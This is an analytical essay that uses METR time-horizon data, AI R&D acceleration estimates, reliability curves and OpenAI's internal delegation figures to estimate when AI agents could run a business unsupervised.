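Two recent studies reanalyzed METR's data. ErnestScribbler's, posted on 29 November 2026, changed the doubling time by less than 10%, or less than about eleven days for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The possible error in the levels matters more. They could be off by a factor of 2.3, so the starting level could be anywhere from 22 to 115 hours. That could shift a projected date in either direction by up to 4.3 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, 5.2 months if it is 4.3, and 8.4 months if it is 7.

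ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. People who give up on a task would usually have needed longer than those who finished it, so averaging only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes the projected dates 1.3 to 2 months earlier at the November pace. Treating the human times as uncertain widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

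METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would have finished them faster than average professionals. METR would then have understated the horizons of recent agents more than those of older ones, because recent agents' horizons depend mostly on the hard tasks. True growth would therefore be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

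In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve, and fitted one curve for all 26 models. Their version better predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting, which supports their finding that progress from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks was easy.

This could mean that the horizon won't keep doubling as fast as it has recently. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings. Nearly half of the progress behind the 4.3-month figure came from the easy stretch, since it took 3.1 doublings to get from 3.5 minutes to 30.

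The doublings since then haven't been slower, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already past the flat part of the curve, had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings at 3.7 months each. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they agree with the November estimate and make it hard to attribute the fast pace to the flat part of the curve alone.

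Extrapolating beyond 30 hours is harder, because Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks that long. They see no reason in advance why longer tasks should keep to the same near-straight line. If there were another flat stretch between 50 and 500 hours, agents would cross it quickly, while a steep one would take them years, even if their underlying ability grew at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated that ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So the smooth exponential may reflect steady growth in ability, but how much each further step in ability will lengthen the horizon is unknown.

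Confidence intervals on projected dates often leave out uncertainty about the choice of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a 167-hour task and gets a range of dates by resampling the models 10,000 times. This range reflects which models are in the fit, but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. The fit also leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours, and those are the most recent ones.

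The past data also can't show which way the trend will bend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different growth curves fit the January data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Choosing between them requires an argument about what causes the growth.

### Why growth could speed up

The main argument for faster growth is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (reported in EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). For capabilities in general, METR estimated that progress had accelerated about twofold, with an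 interval of 1.3 to 3 (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers must be getting if the estimate is right. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Capabilities depend on training compute and methods, and AI researchers mainly speed up progress on methods. For overall progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model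 where the two matter equally and output grows with the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold increase in effective labour, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report.

From there, better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case the doubling time would fall sharply, and the choice between 3.6 and 4.3 months would hardly matter.

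Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the main uncertainty as whether extra research labour will keep adding to total research effort if computing power doesn't grow faster too. A twofold speed-up from labour alone shows that a shortage of computing power isn't yet holding progress back severely, but it could do so later, when researchers have more ideas than they can test. Some new methods may also prove useful only in larger training runs, which extra labour doesn't make cheaper. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than he did before, but he still thinks progress could fail to keep accelerating after that.

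The horizon data show a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's index does. A 1.9-fold speed-up would have cut the horizon doubling time from 4.3 months to 2.3. That is within the November interval but near its fast end, and the central estimate of 3.6 months is only a 1.2-fold speed-up. The comparison is loose, because the index covers one company and a trend line fitted over several years only partly reflects a change in the final year. Still, the 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI gave to the public models in the study, so halving it because of the Anthropic finding would count some of that help twice.

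### Why growth could slow down

The argument for a slowdown is that the method behind the recent speed-up will become more expensive to scale. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. At first this used a small share of the computing power that went into a model, so developers could increase it many times over at little extra cost. Once it takes up a large share, increasing it tenfold means making the whole training budget several times larger.

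After METR's January revision, one forecaster used this argument to predict that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. In this account, two years of fast growth had made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, and that gain would remain. The forecaster also expected growth in computing power to slow after 2030, when further expansion would cost trillions of dollars.

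The first half of the prediction has not come true. If horizons had returned to doubling every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, they would have grown from 5.3 hours to about 17 hours in the year to late November 2026. METR's trend and the working-week result for GPT-6 Astra both put the frontier at two to three times that. Growing from 5.3 hours to 40 within a year takes 2.9 doublings, an average of at most 4.1 months each. The upper end of METR's November interval, 4.9 months, is also well below seven.

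Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026, her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and the trend value of 50 hours is above her 80th percentile.

The prediction for 2027 remains open. A trend line that runs through older models would not show a slowdown that began in the autumn, and the reasoning about training costs still applies to a later date. The predicted timing had little support, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how much further reinforcement learning can grow. Its past effects have also been hard to predict. ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would lead to eight-hour horizons by August 2025. The increase happened but produced no big jump, and progress was about 50% faster than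 the historical rate.

The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore works best. It found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems drives the trend, how long the trend lasts depends on how much more of this training developers can afford, and it may not extend to other kinds of work.

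### Formulas for a changing pace

A constant doubling time is the middle case between these arguments. Forecasters can represent the others by letting each doubling take a fixed percentage less or more time than the one before. Let D be the length of the first doubling in months and N the number of doublings needed. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take D, 0.9D, 0.81D and so on, and the total is

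months to wait = D × (1 − 0.9^N) ÷ 0.1

If each takes 10% more time than the last, the total is

months to wait = D × (1.1^N − 1) ÷ 0.1

With D at 3.6 months, the waits are as follows.

| Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less | Constant pace | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 months | 7.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 4 | 12.4 months | 14.4 months | 16.7 months |
| 6 | 16.9 months | 21.6 months | 27.8 months |
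| 8 | 20.5 months | 28.8 months | 41.2 months |
| 10 | 23.4 months | 36.0 months | 57.4 months |

For a job that needs two doublings, the change of pace hardly matters, and a forecaster can ignore the dispute about AI research and training costs. For a job that needs ten, the slower and faster paces give dates almost three years apart. Slowing adds 21 months to the wait, more than the 13 months that speeding up removes.

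Under the accelerating formula, the wait approaches 10 × D, or 36 months, as N grows, because 0.9^N shrinks towards zero. Every horizon, however long, would therefore be reached by December 2029. No real process behaves like this for ever, because training runs and experiments take time, so the formula is useful for a handful of doublings but misleading for dozens. The slowing formula has no such limit. Its eighth doubling takes seven months, so growth would return to its old pace in October 2029, at least two years after the date in the early-2026 prediction.

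The accelerating case assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That is a round number, and no study has estimated it. As a rough historical comparison, going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 50 hours takes 9.7 doublings. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 over that span, each doubling took about 7% less time than the one before. The assumed speed-up per doubling is therefore somewhat larger than it has been since 2023, but far smaller than in Cotra's extrapolation.

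## How reliable the agent must be

The 50-hour starting level describes an agent that fails half of all tasks of that length. Few owners would hand a business to such an agent. If running the business for a month were as hard as one of these tasks, and each month's result were independent of the last, the agent would have a one in 4,096 chance of twelve good months in a row. With a monthly success rate of 80%, the chance would still be only 7%. It would be 54% with a rate of 95%, and 89% with a rate of 99%.

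### Thresholds for three kinds of business

For an owner to at least break even on average, the chance that the agent fails in a given month must be no higher than the amount it saves per month divided by the cost of a failed month. The amounts in the following examples are invented.

For a cheap online shop with little stock and no employees, a failed month might cost $10,000 in lost stock and refunds. If the agent saves $2,000 a month in wages, the owner breaks even at a 20% chance of failure, so the reliability threshold is 80%. In a firm with staff, a failed month may mean unpaid wages or an unlawful dismissal. If the agent saves $5,000 a month and such a failure costs $100,000, the threshold is 95%. A firm that holds customers' money might save $10,000 a month and lose $1 million in a failed one, which puts the threshold at 99%. That figure is a minimum, because the firm's customers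 would bear much of the loss and get none of the saving.

METR similarly wrote in its January note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures matter a great deal and are hard to spot. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post about the January data, also says that users need more reliability when failure is expensive and when success is hard to verify. Business decisions are often hard to verify. For example, a bad supplier contract can look fine for months.

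People fail too, so the agent should be compared with the manager it would replace. *Improved visualizations of METR Time Horizons paper* warns against treating 99% as human level, because people's own success rate on some tasks may be below 90% or even 80%. If a human manager has one disastrous month in 50, an owner who can accept five more per hundred months could accept an agent that avoids disaster in 93% of months.

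### From a threshold to a factor

The reliability factor follows from METR's logistic curve. Setting the probability of success to p and solving for the ratio of the agent's 50% horizon to the length of the task gives

reliability factor = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(0.693 ÷ β)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and β is the slope. The term in the first bracket is the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 at 80%.

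Any pair of published horizons gives the slope. *tdko's shortform* recorded at the time that GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's were 2 hours 41 minutes and 31 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. The average ratio is about 5.3, or 2.4 doublings. The exponent in the formula is then 1.207, and the factor is about 14 at 90%, 35 at 95% and 250 at 99%.

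The ratio looks much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. If that ratio were right, an 80% threshold would require almost one more doubling, and the 50% horizon would be about 2,000 times the 99% horizon.

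METR's analysis suggests that the ratio of 10 comes largely from how the curve is fitted. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail trivial ones. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours.

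METR got a ratio of 5.2 for Opus 4.6 when it fitted a single slope to all models, and 6 when it kept separate slopes but corrected for errors in the human timings. The single slope predicted held-out results best, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. So 5.3 remains a reasonable ratio for 2026 models.

However, dividing a published 50% horizon by 5.3 can overstate an agent's 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it gives 2.3 hours, while the single-slope fit with corrected timings gives 1.5 hours. The difference is 0.6 of a doubling, or about two months at 3.6 months per doubling. The error is largest for agents near the limit of what a suite can measure, so it should be smaller for the 50-hour starting level, which was measured on a suite with much longer tasks.

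### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes METR's results without explaining them. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Long tasks have more steps, and any step can end the attempt, so the agent might have the same chance of failing in every hour of the task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks completes a quarter of twenty-hour tasks. The formulas are

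probability of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

reliability factor = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability threshold | Factor, logistic curve | Doublings | Months | Factor, constant failure rate | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.3 | 2.4 | 9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 3.8 | 14 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 35 | 5.1 | 18 | 13.5 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 99% | 250 | 8.0 | 29 | 69 | 6.1 | 22 |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% delays the projected date by six to nine months, and raising it from 80% to 99% delays it by a further 16 to 20 months. These estimates assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

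*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different rationale for the logistic curve. It treats a task's length like a chess player's rating, which is derived from the results of contests. A longer task is then a stronger opponent, and the post argues that this explains the data about as well as treating the task as a longer series of chances to fail. On this view, agents sometimes fail short tasks too, because their odds of success improve only gradually as tasks get shorter.

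Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He was persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. It fell for every model. The Weibull and logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, each doing better on seven models. They agree between 20% and 80% reliability but diverge at high reliability. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. This would add 4.3 doublings, or 16 months, to the 29 months in the table. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

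The falling risk may be an illusion, though. If the chance of failure per hour is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, agents fail the hard tasks early, and the combined results look as if risk declines with length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a mixture could produce a logistic curve whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon. METR's typical ratio is 5.3, which meets this condition. The same curve is also compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

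Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these possibilities. For all five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure, under assumptions that the data can't verify. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also finds that risk accelerates over a run, and advises companies to plan for less than a constant failure rate would allow.

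The logistic factor is the safer choice for an owner deciding whether to hand over a business, whichever explanation is right. The owner doesn't know in advance whether the business is one of the hard cases, and METR's curve averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length. The constant-rate factors are better treated as an optimistic case.

### The chain of 30 jobs

If the month is a chain of 30 separate one-hour jobs, an 80% chance of a clean month requires a 99.3% success rate per job. With a constant failure rate, that needs a 50% horizon of about 93 hours. On the logistic curve it needs about 370 hours, which is two more doublings and would take another seven months. A single 30-hour task at 80% would need a 50% horizon of only 160 hours on the logistic curve. Splitting the same work into separate jobs makes it harder on paper because the curve leaves a small chance of failure on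 each short job, and those chances add up over 30 jobs.

The 370-hour figure is based on the assumption that the jobs succeed or fail independently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring reliability, applies the same assumption to repeated attempts at one task. If attempts are independent, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts should be about 7.5 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, reported by Zhao, found that it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which means an agent that succeeds at a task once usually succeeds at it again.

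A business that repeats one job every day can therefore use an agent with a 50% horizon well below 370 hours. In Zhao's model, the horizon shortens by a factor that grows as a power of the number of attempts, and the observed ratios put that power at about 0.62. Thirty attempts then shorten the horizon 8.2 times, so an 80% chance of completing the same one-hour job 30 times without failure requires a 50% horizon of about 44 hours. Extending a pattern from four attempts to 30 is speculative, but it shows how much the required horizon depends on the variety of the work. A shop that reorders the same stock every day would need close to 44 hours, while one that faces a new kind of problem every day would need close to 370.

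### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The factor of 250 is extrapolated from a curve and has not been measured directly. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. According to METR's January note, each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, more than the 228 in the whole January suite. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

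The 80% horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR doesn't estimate it independently but reads it off a curve determined by the 50% horizon and the slope. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task. METR's note describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought".

Estimates of an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, vary widely. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon is 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this spread, since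 it pools every task of a given length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's are so short because Moss's model treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

METR's reply is convincing enough that the 5.3 shouldn't be multiplied by another ten. But two carefully built models of nearly the same data differ by a factor of about 20 at 80% reliability, or over four doublings, and the difference can only be larger at 99%.

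### Whether reliability grows as fast as the horizon

A fixed reliability factor assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. They are similar partly because both horizons come from the same curve and move together unless its slope changes. The factor stays the same if the shape of the Weibull curve does. Hamilton's results give some further support, since they showed no clear link between that shape and a model's size, and Ord notes that the shape has changed little as models improved.

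However, the published 50% horizon grew about fivefold from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* reported that some METR staff attributed the gap to noise in the 50% figures. The flattened curve described above would also produce such a gap. Even taken at face value, the 80% figures doubled about every four months, close to the main trend, although METR changed its task suite in between.

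The 99% threshold raises a further problem, because agents may make careless mistakes at a rate that doesn't depend on task length. In one of its alternative fits, METR capped success on the easiest tasks at 99.5%, a figure inspired by research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. An agent with that ceiling would have at most an 86% chance of completing 30 independent jobs without an error, however long its horizon, and at most a 22% chance of completing 300 smaller ones. If such a ceiling exists, the projected dates for high thresholds are too early, because they assume that a longer horizon removes every kind of failure.

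### Retries, checks and several agents

An owner might not have to wait for a longer horizon if an unreliable agent can try again. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. Near its horizon, GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, so unlimited retries could raise its success rate to at most 67%. On the logistic curve, that increase is equivalent to 1.2 doublings of the horizon, or about four months of progress.

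Retrying also requires some way to recognise a good result before acting on it. An agent that drafts a contract five times, for example, needs a way to tell which draft is good before signing, because it can sign only once.

If a check catches three in four failures and the agent repairs them in time, reliability rises from 80% to 95%. To get the same improvement without the check, the agent's time horizon would have to double 2.7 times, which would take ten months. Going from 80% to 99% would require catching and repairing 19 in 20 failures.

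The check doesn't have to cover everything the agent does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A business could concentrate its checks on similarly consequential actions, such as payments, contracts and messages to staff.

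How well an agent works depends on how easily a computer can tell a good decision from a bad one. This is often simple in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that agents can complete very large programming tasks when checking the results takes little effort or money. A shop can automatically check that a price exceeds the cost of the goods or that an invoice matches an order, but not whether a new employee will turn up on time.

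Adding more agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If three agents each get 90% of jobs right and fail independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If all three fail the same jobs, the vote is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single agent, and costs three times as much. Claudius and its chief executive ran on the same model and often missed the same errors, so checking an agent's work with a copy of itself probably improves reliability much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

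Owners can also lower the reliability threshold by limiting how much a failure can cost. In the example of the firm with staff, a failed month costs $100,000. If the owner sets a spending limit and bars the agent from signing long contracts before the month begins, the cost might fall to $25,000. With the same $5,000 saving, the owner would then break even at 80% reliability instead of 95%, and the projected date would come ten months earlier. Nobody would have to supervise the agent during the month, but the business would have to manage without large orders and long leases.

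## How much weaker agents are at business work than on test tasks

The reliability factors all come from METR's test tasks, which have clear instructions and a program to score the result. Business work often has neither, so agents have shorter horizons there, and the domain penalty corrects for this.

### What sets the size of the penalty

The penalty counts only what is harder for agents than for people. Renegotiating a lease takes a manager longer than renewing it, but the extra time is already part of the task's length. Renegotiating raises the penalty only if agents fail at it more often than at a programming task that takes a person just as long.

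METR's 2025 paper rated tasks on 16 "messiness" features. A review on the blog emptysqua.re lists several, including mistakes that can't be undone, attempts that use up limited resources, events that may have causes other than one's own actions, and success that is hard to measure. These features hindered agents more than people, and they are all common in a shop. A manager can't take back an email sent to every customer, and money spent on one advertisement isn't available for the next. If sales rise in the week of a price cut, the weather may have caused it.

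Agents also do worse when goals are unclear. METR found that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. A program can check that a product page has a price and a picture, but the owner also wants the page to persuade people to buy.

An agent that learns the result of a decision months later can't correct itself the way it would after a failed software test. Slow feedback also makes agents harder to train. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

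METR's self-contained tasks also leave out other people, who, unlike a software bug, can change tactics while an agent is dealing with them. A customer who fails to get a refund with one story may try another, much as the journalists did to get free goods from the newsroom shop.

### METR's measurements in other fields

In METR's 2025 comparison across domains, agents' time horizons differed by orders of magnitude, and their doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to spread over several orders of magnitude, so it would not be unusual for horizons on a particular kind of work to be 10 or even 100 times shorter than on test tasks. But the comparison doesn't show where business work falls.

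The November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues came closer to testing the qualities that matter in business, because it included tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and said the shortfall didn't surprise him.

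A score of zero gives only a minimum for the penalty. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to design a useful test, and agents succeed at most one time in 20. On METR's curve, the agents' 50% horizon for this work is then at most 40 ÷ 35, or 1.1 hours, and the penalty is at least 40. Both inputs are invented, and few shop decisions are as open-ended as inventing a test for AI, though deciding what kind of shop to open might be.

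### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The best measurements of agents in real work come from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
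|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates can be converted into a horizon. The midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 hours. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's curve, an agent that completes 46% of tasks that long has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. Extrapolating METR's trend back from 50 hours on 1 December gives about 35 hours for October. The domain penalty is therefore 35 ÷ 2.3, or roughly 15. The longer band gives similar results, with a horizon of 2.7 hours and a penalty of 13.

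A penalty of 15 adds 3.9 doublings to the requirement, or 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

#### What the comparison assumes

The estimated penalty of 15 assumes that METR's trend is correct, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for errors of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's researchers were using agents as good as the best public ones. People often pick a cheaper or faster model, and if the agents in use were three months behind the trend, the penalty would be 8 rather than 15.

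OpenAI's way of judging success could make the estimated penalty too small or too large. In an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures also exclude such tasks, and agents failed many of them unnoticed, the true penalty is larger than estimated. It could instead be smaller, because a task doesn't count as completed unaided if a researcher stepped in to save time, even if the agent would have finished it alone.

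The largest uncertainty is whose time OpenAI is estimating. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff on METR's own code. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" means the time of a researcher who already knows the project, the same task could take a newcomer a week. In that case, using newcomers' hours would remove most or all of the penalty.

| Change to the comparison | Penalty at 50% |
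|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| METR's horizons are 2.3 times too high or too low | 6.5 to 35 |
| Agents in use are three months behind the trend | 8 |
| A further fifth of tasks had no clear outcome, and agents failed them all | 24 |
| One delegated task in ten is impossible | 12 |
| OpenAI's hours are those of insiders, converted to newcomers' hours | 0.8 to 3 |

The conversion in the last row makes sense only if the business month is also measured in newcomers' hours. A newcomer would need several times a manager's 167 hours, and the longer task would cancel out the smaller penalty. So 15 is still the right figure for a month of 167 hours, even if much of it reflects missing context.

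#### Differences between kinds of task

According to EconoTimes, between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). If both kinds of task take a person about 2.8 hours, the agents' 50% horizon is 14 hours for monitoring and 45 minutes for inference code, which gives penalties of 2.5 and 47.

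The weak result is in software, where METR's tests show agents at their strongest, so the field alone doesn't determine how much weaker agents are at business work than on tests. Inference code has to fit a large private system, and an error may show up only under heavy use, whereas an agent monitoring a training run mostly has to notice that something looks wrong and report it. In a shop, checking stock levels resembles the monitoring, while changing the prices, the supplier and the delivery schedule together is probably closer to the inference code.

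### Naam's case for a larger penalty

In his November 2026 essay, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. Researchers build them from tasks that a machine can mark, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones. In his comparison, benchmark scores predict 80% horizons 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. The Google data come from the published model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

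He also compares his estimates with the 80% horizon that the best model available on 1 September should have had, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so his figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he is right, agents fail one in five tasks that take a researcher about ten minutes.

#### The benchmark figure is a reconstruction

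The benchmark horizons in Naam's ratios were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, not measured by METR. An error in the conversion would change every ratio.

METR's own trend provides a check on the ratio of 33. It puts the 50% horizon at 35 hours in October, so the 80% horizon should be 35 ÷ 5.3, or 6.6 hours. If Naam used the same 12 minutes throughout, his prediction for OpenAI's models is 33 × 12 minutes, which is also 6.6 hours. The data are too imprecise to expect such a close match, but it means that the ratio doesn't depend on the index.

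The ratio of 133 doesn't pass the same check. For 1 September, METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 5.3 hours, a fifth of the 26.7 hours from the index. Using METR's figure reduces the ratio to about 26. The larger ratio may also compare OpenAI's staff with a rival's model. One objection to Naam's essay is that Anthropic was well ahead in September. If so, part of the gap is between companies rather than between tests and work.

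#### Some of the tasks may be impossible

METR's tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. No agent or person could do either, so these requests shouldn't count towards the penalty.

This objection matters much more at 80% than at 50%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 46% of all tasks completes 51% of the possible ones, and the penalty at the 50% level falls only from 15 to 12. But to complete 80% of all tasks, the agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones. Naam's 12 minutes would then be an 89% horizon on the possible tasks. The 80% horizon on those tasks would be about 28 minutes, and the penalty would fall from 33 to 14.

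If more than one task in five were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, however short the tasks were. The share of impossible tasks is unknown, but it was at most 21% for monitoring, where the success rate was 79%. A share of one in ten seems plausible for research, where people often don't know whether something will work until they try. In that case, more than half of Naam's ratio comes from the choice of tasks.

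#### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI's researchers give agents the tasks they think an agent might be able to do, and do many of the others themselves. According to OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so the data include almost none of the work that most resembles management. Agents would presumably do worse on a random sample of everything researchers do, which would make the penalty higher.

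But trying an agent takes a researcher very little effort, so someone who is stuck may hand over a problem the agent is unlikely to solve, and these attempts lower the success rate. The two effects shift the rate in opposite directions and can't be separated in the published figures. For an unsupervised business, the missing planning work seems the more serious problem, because an agent running a shop can't hand the hard decisions back.

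#### Short tasks differ little in difficulty

The 80% ratio may also be unstable. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly become harder between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes the horizons of 9 and 12 minutes. If delegated tasks follow the same pattern, a slight improvement in the agent would move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13. The 50% comparison is safer because 2.3 hours and 35 hours are both above that range, although the data they reanalyzed stop at 30 hours.

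### Why the penalty grows with the reliability threshold

Agents' time horizons are shorter at work than on METR's tests by a factor of 15 at 50% reliability and, by Naam's figures, 33 at 80% reliability. Both figures can be right, because success at work seems to depend less on task length than success on the tests does. The 50% horizon is 5.3 times the 80% horizon on METR's tests, but about 11.6 times at OpenAI (2.3 hours against 12 minutes). Tasks at work therefore have to be shortened more to get the same gain in reliability.

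Real tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an ambiguous request or a missing password. These failures barely affect the task length at which agents succeed half the time, but they use up most of the 20% of failures that an 80% threshold allows. Mixing easy and hard kinds of work has a similar effect. Agents that are bad at inference code will fail some short tasks involving it, which lowers the average success rate on short tasks.

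If the work curve keeps this flatter shape at higher success rates, the penalty grows as follows.

| Reliability threshold | Domain penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 80% | 33 |
| 90% | About 50 |
| 95% | About 80 |
| 99% | About 200 |

Only the first two rows have data behind them. The others extend a curve through two estimates, one of which may include impossible tasks. If one task in ten were impossible, the penalty would be 12 at the 50% level and 14 at the 80% level, so it would barely rise with the threshold. The evidence that the penalty rises is therefore weaker than the evidence for the penalty of 15.

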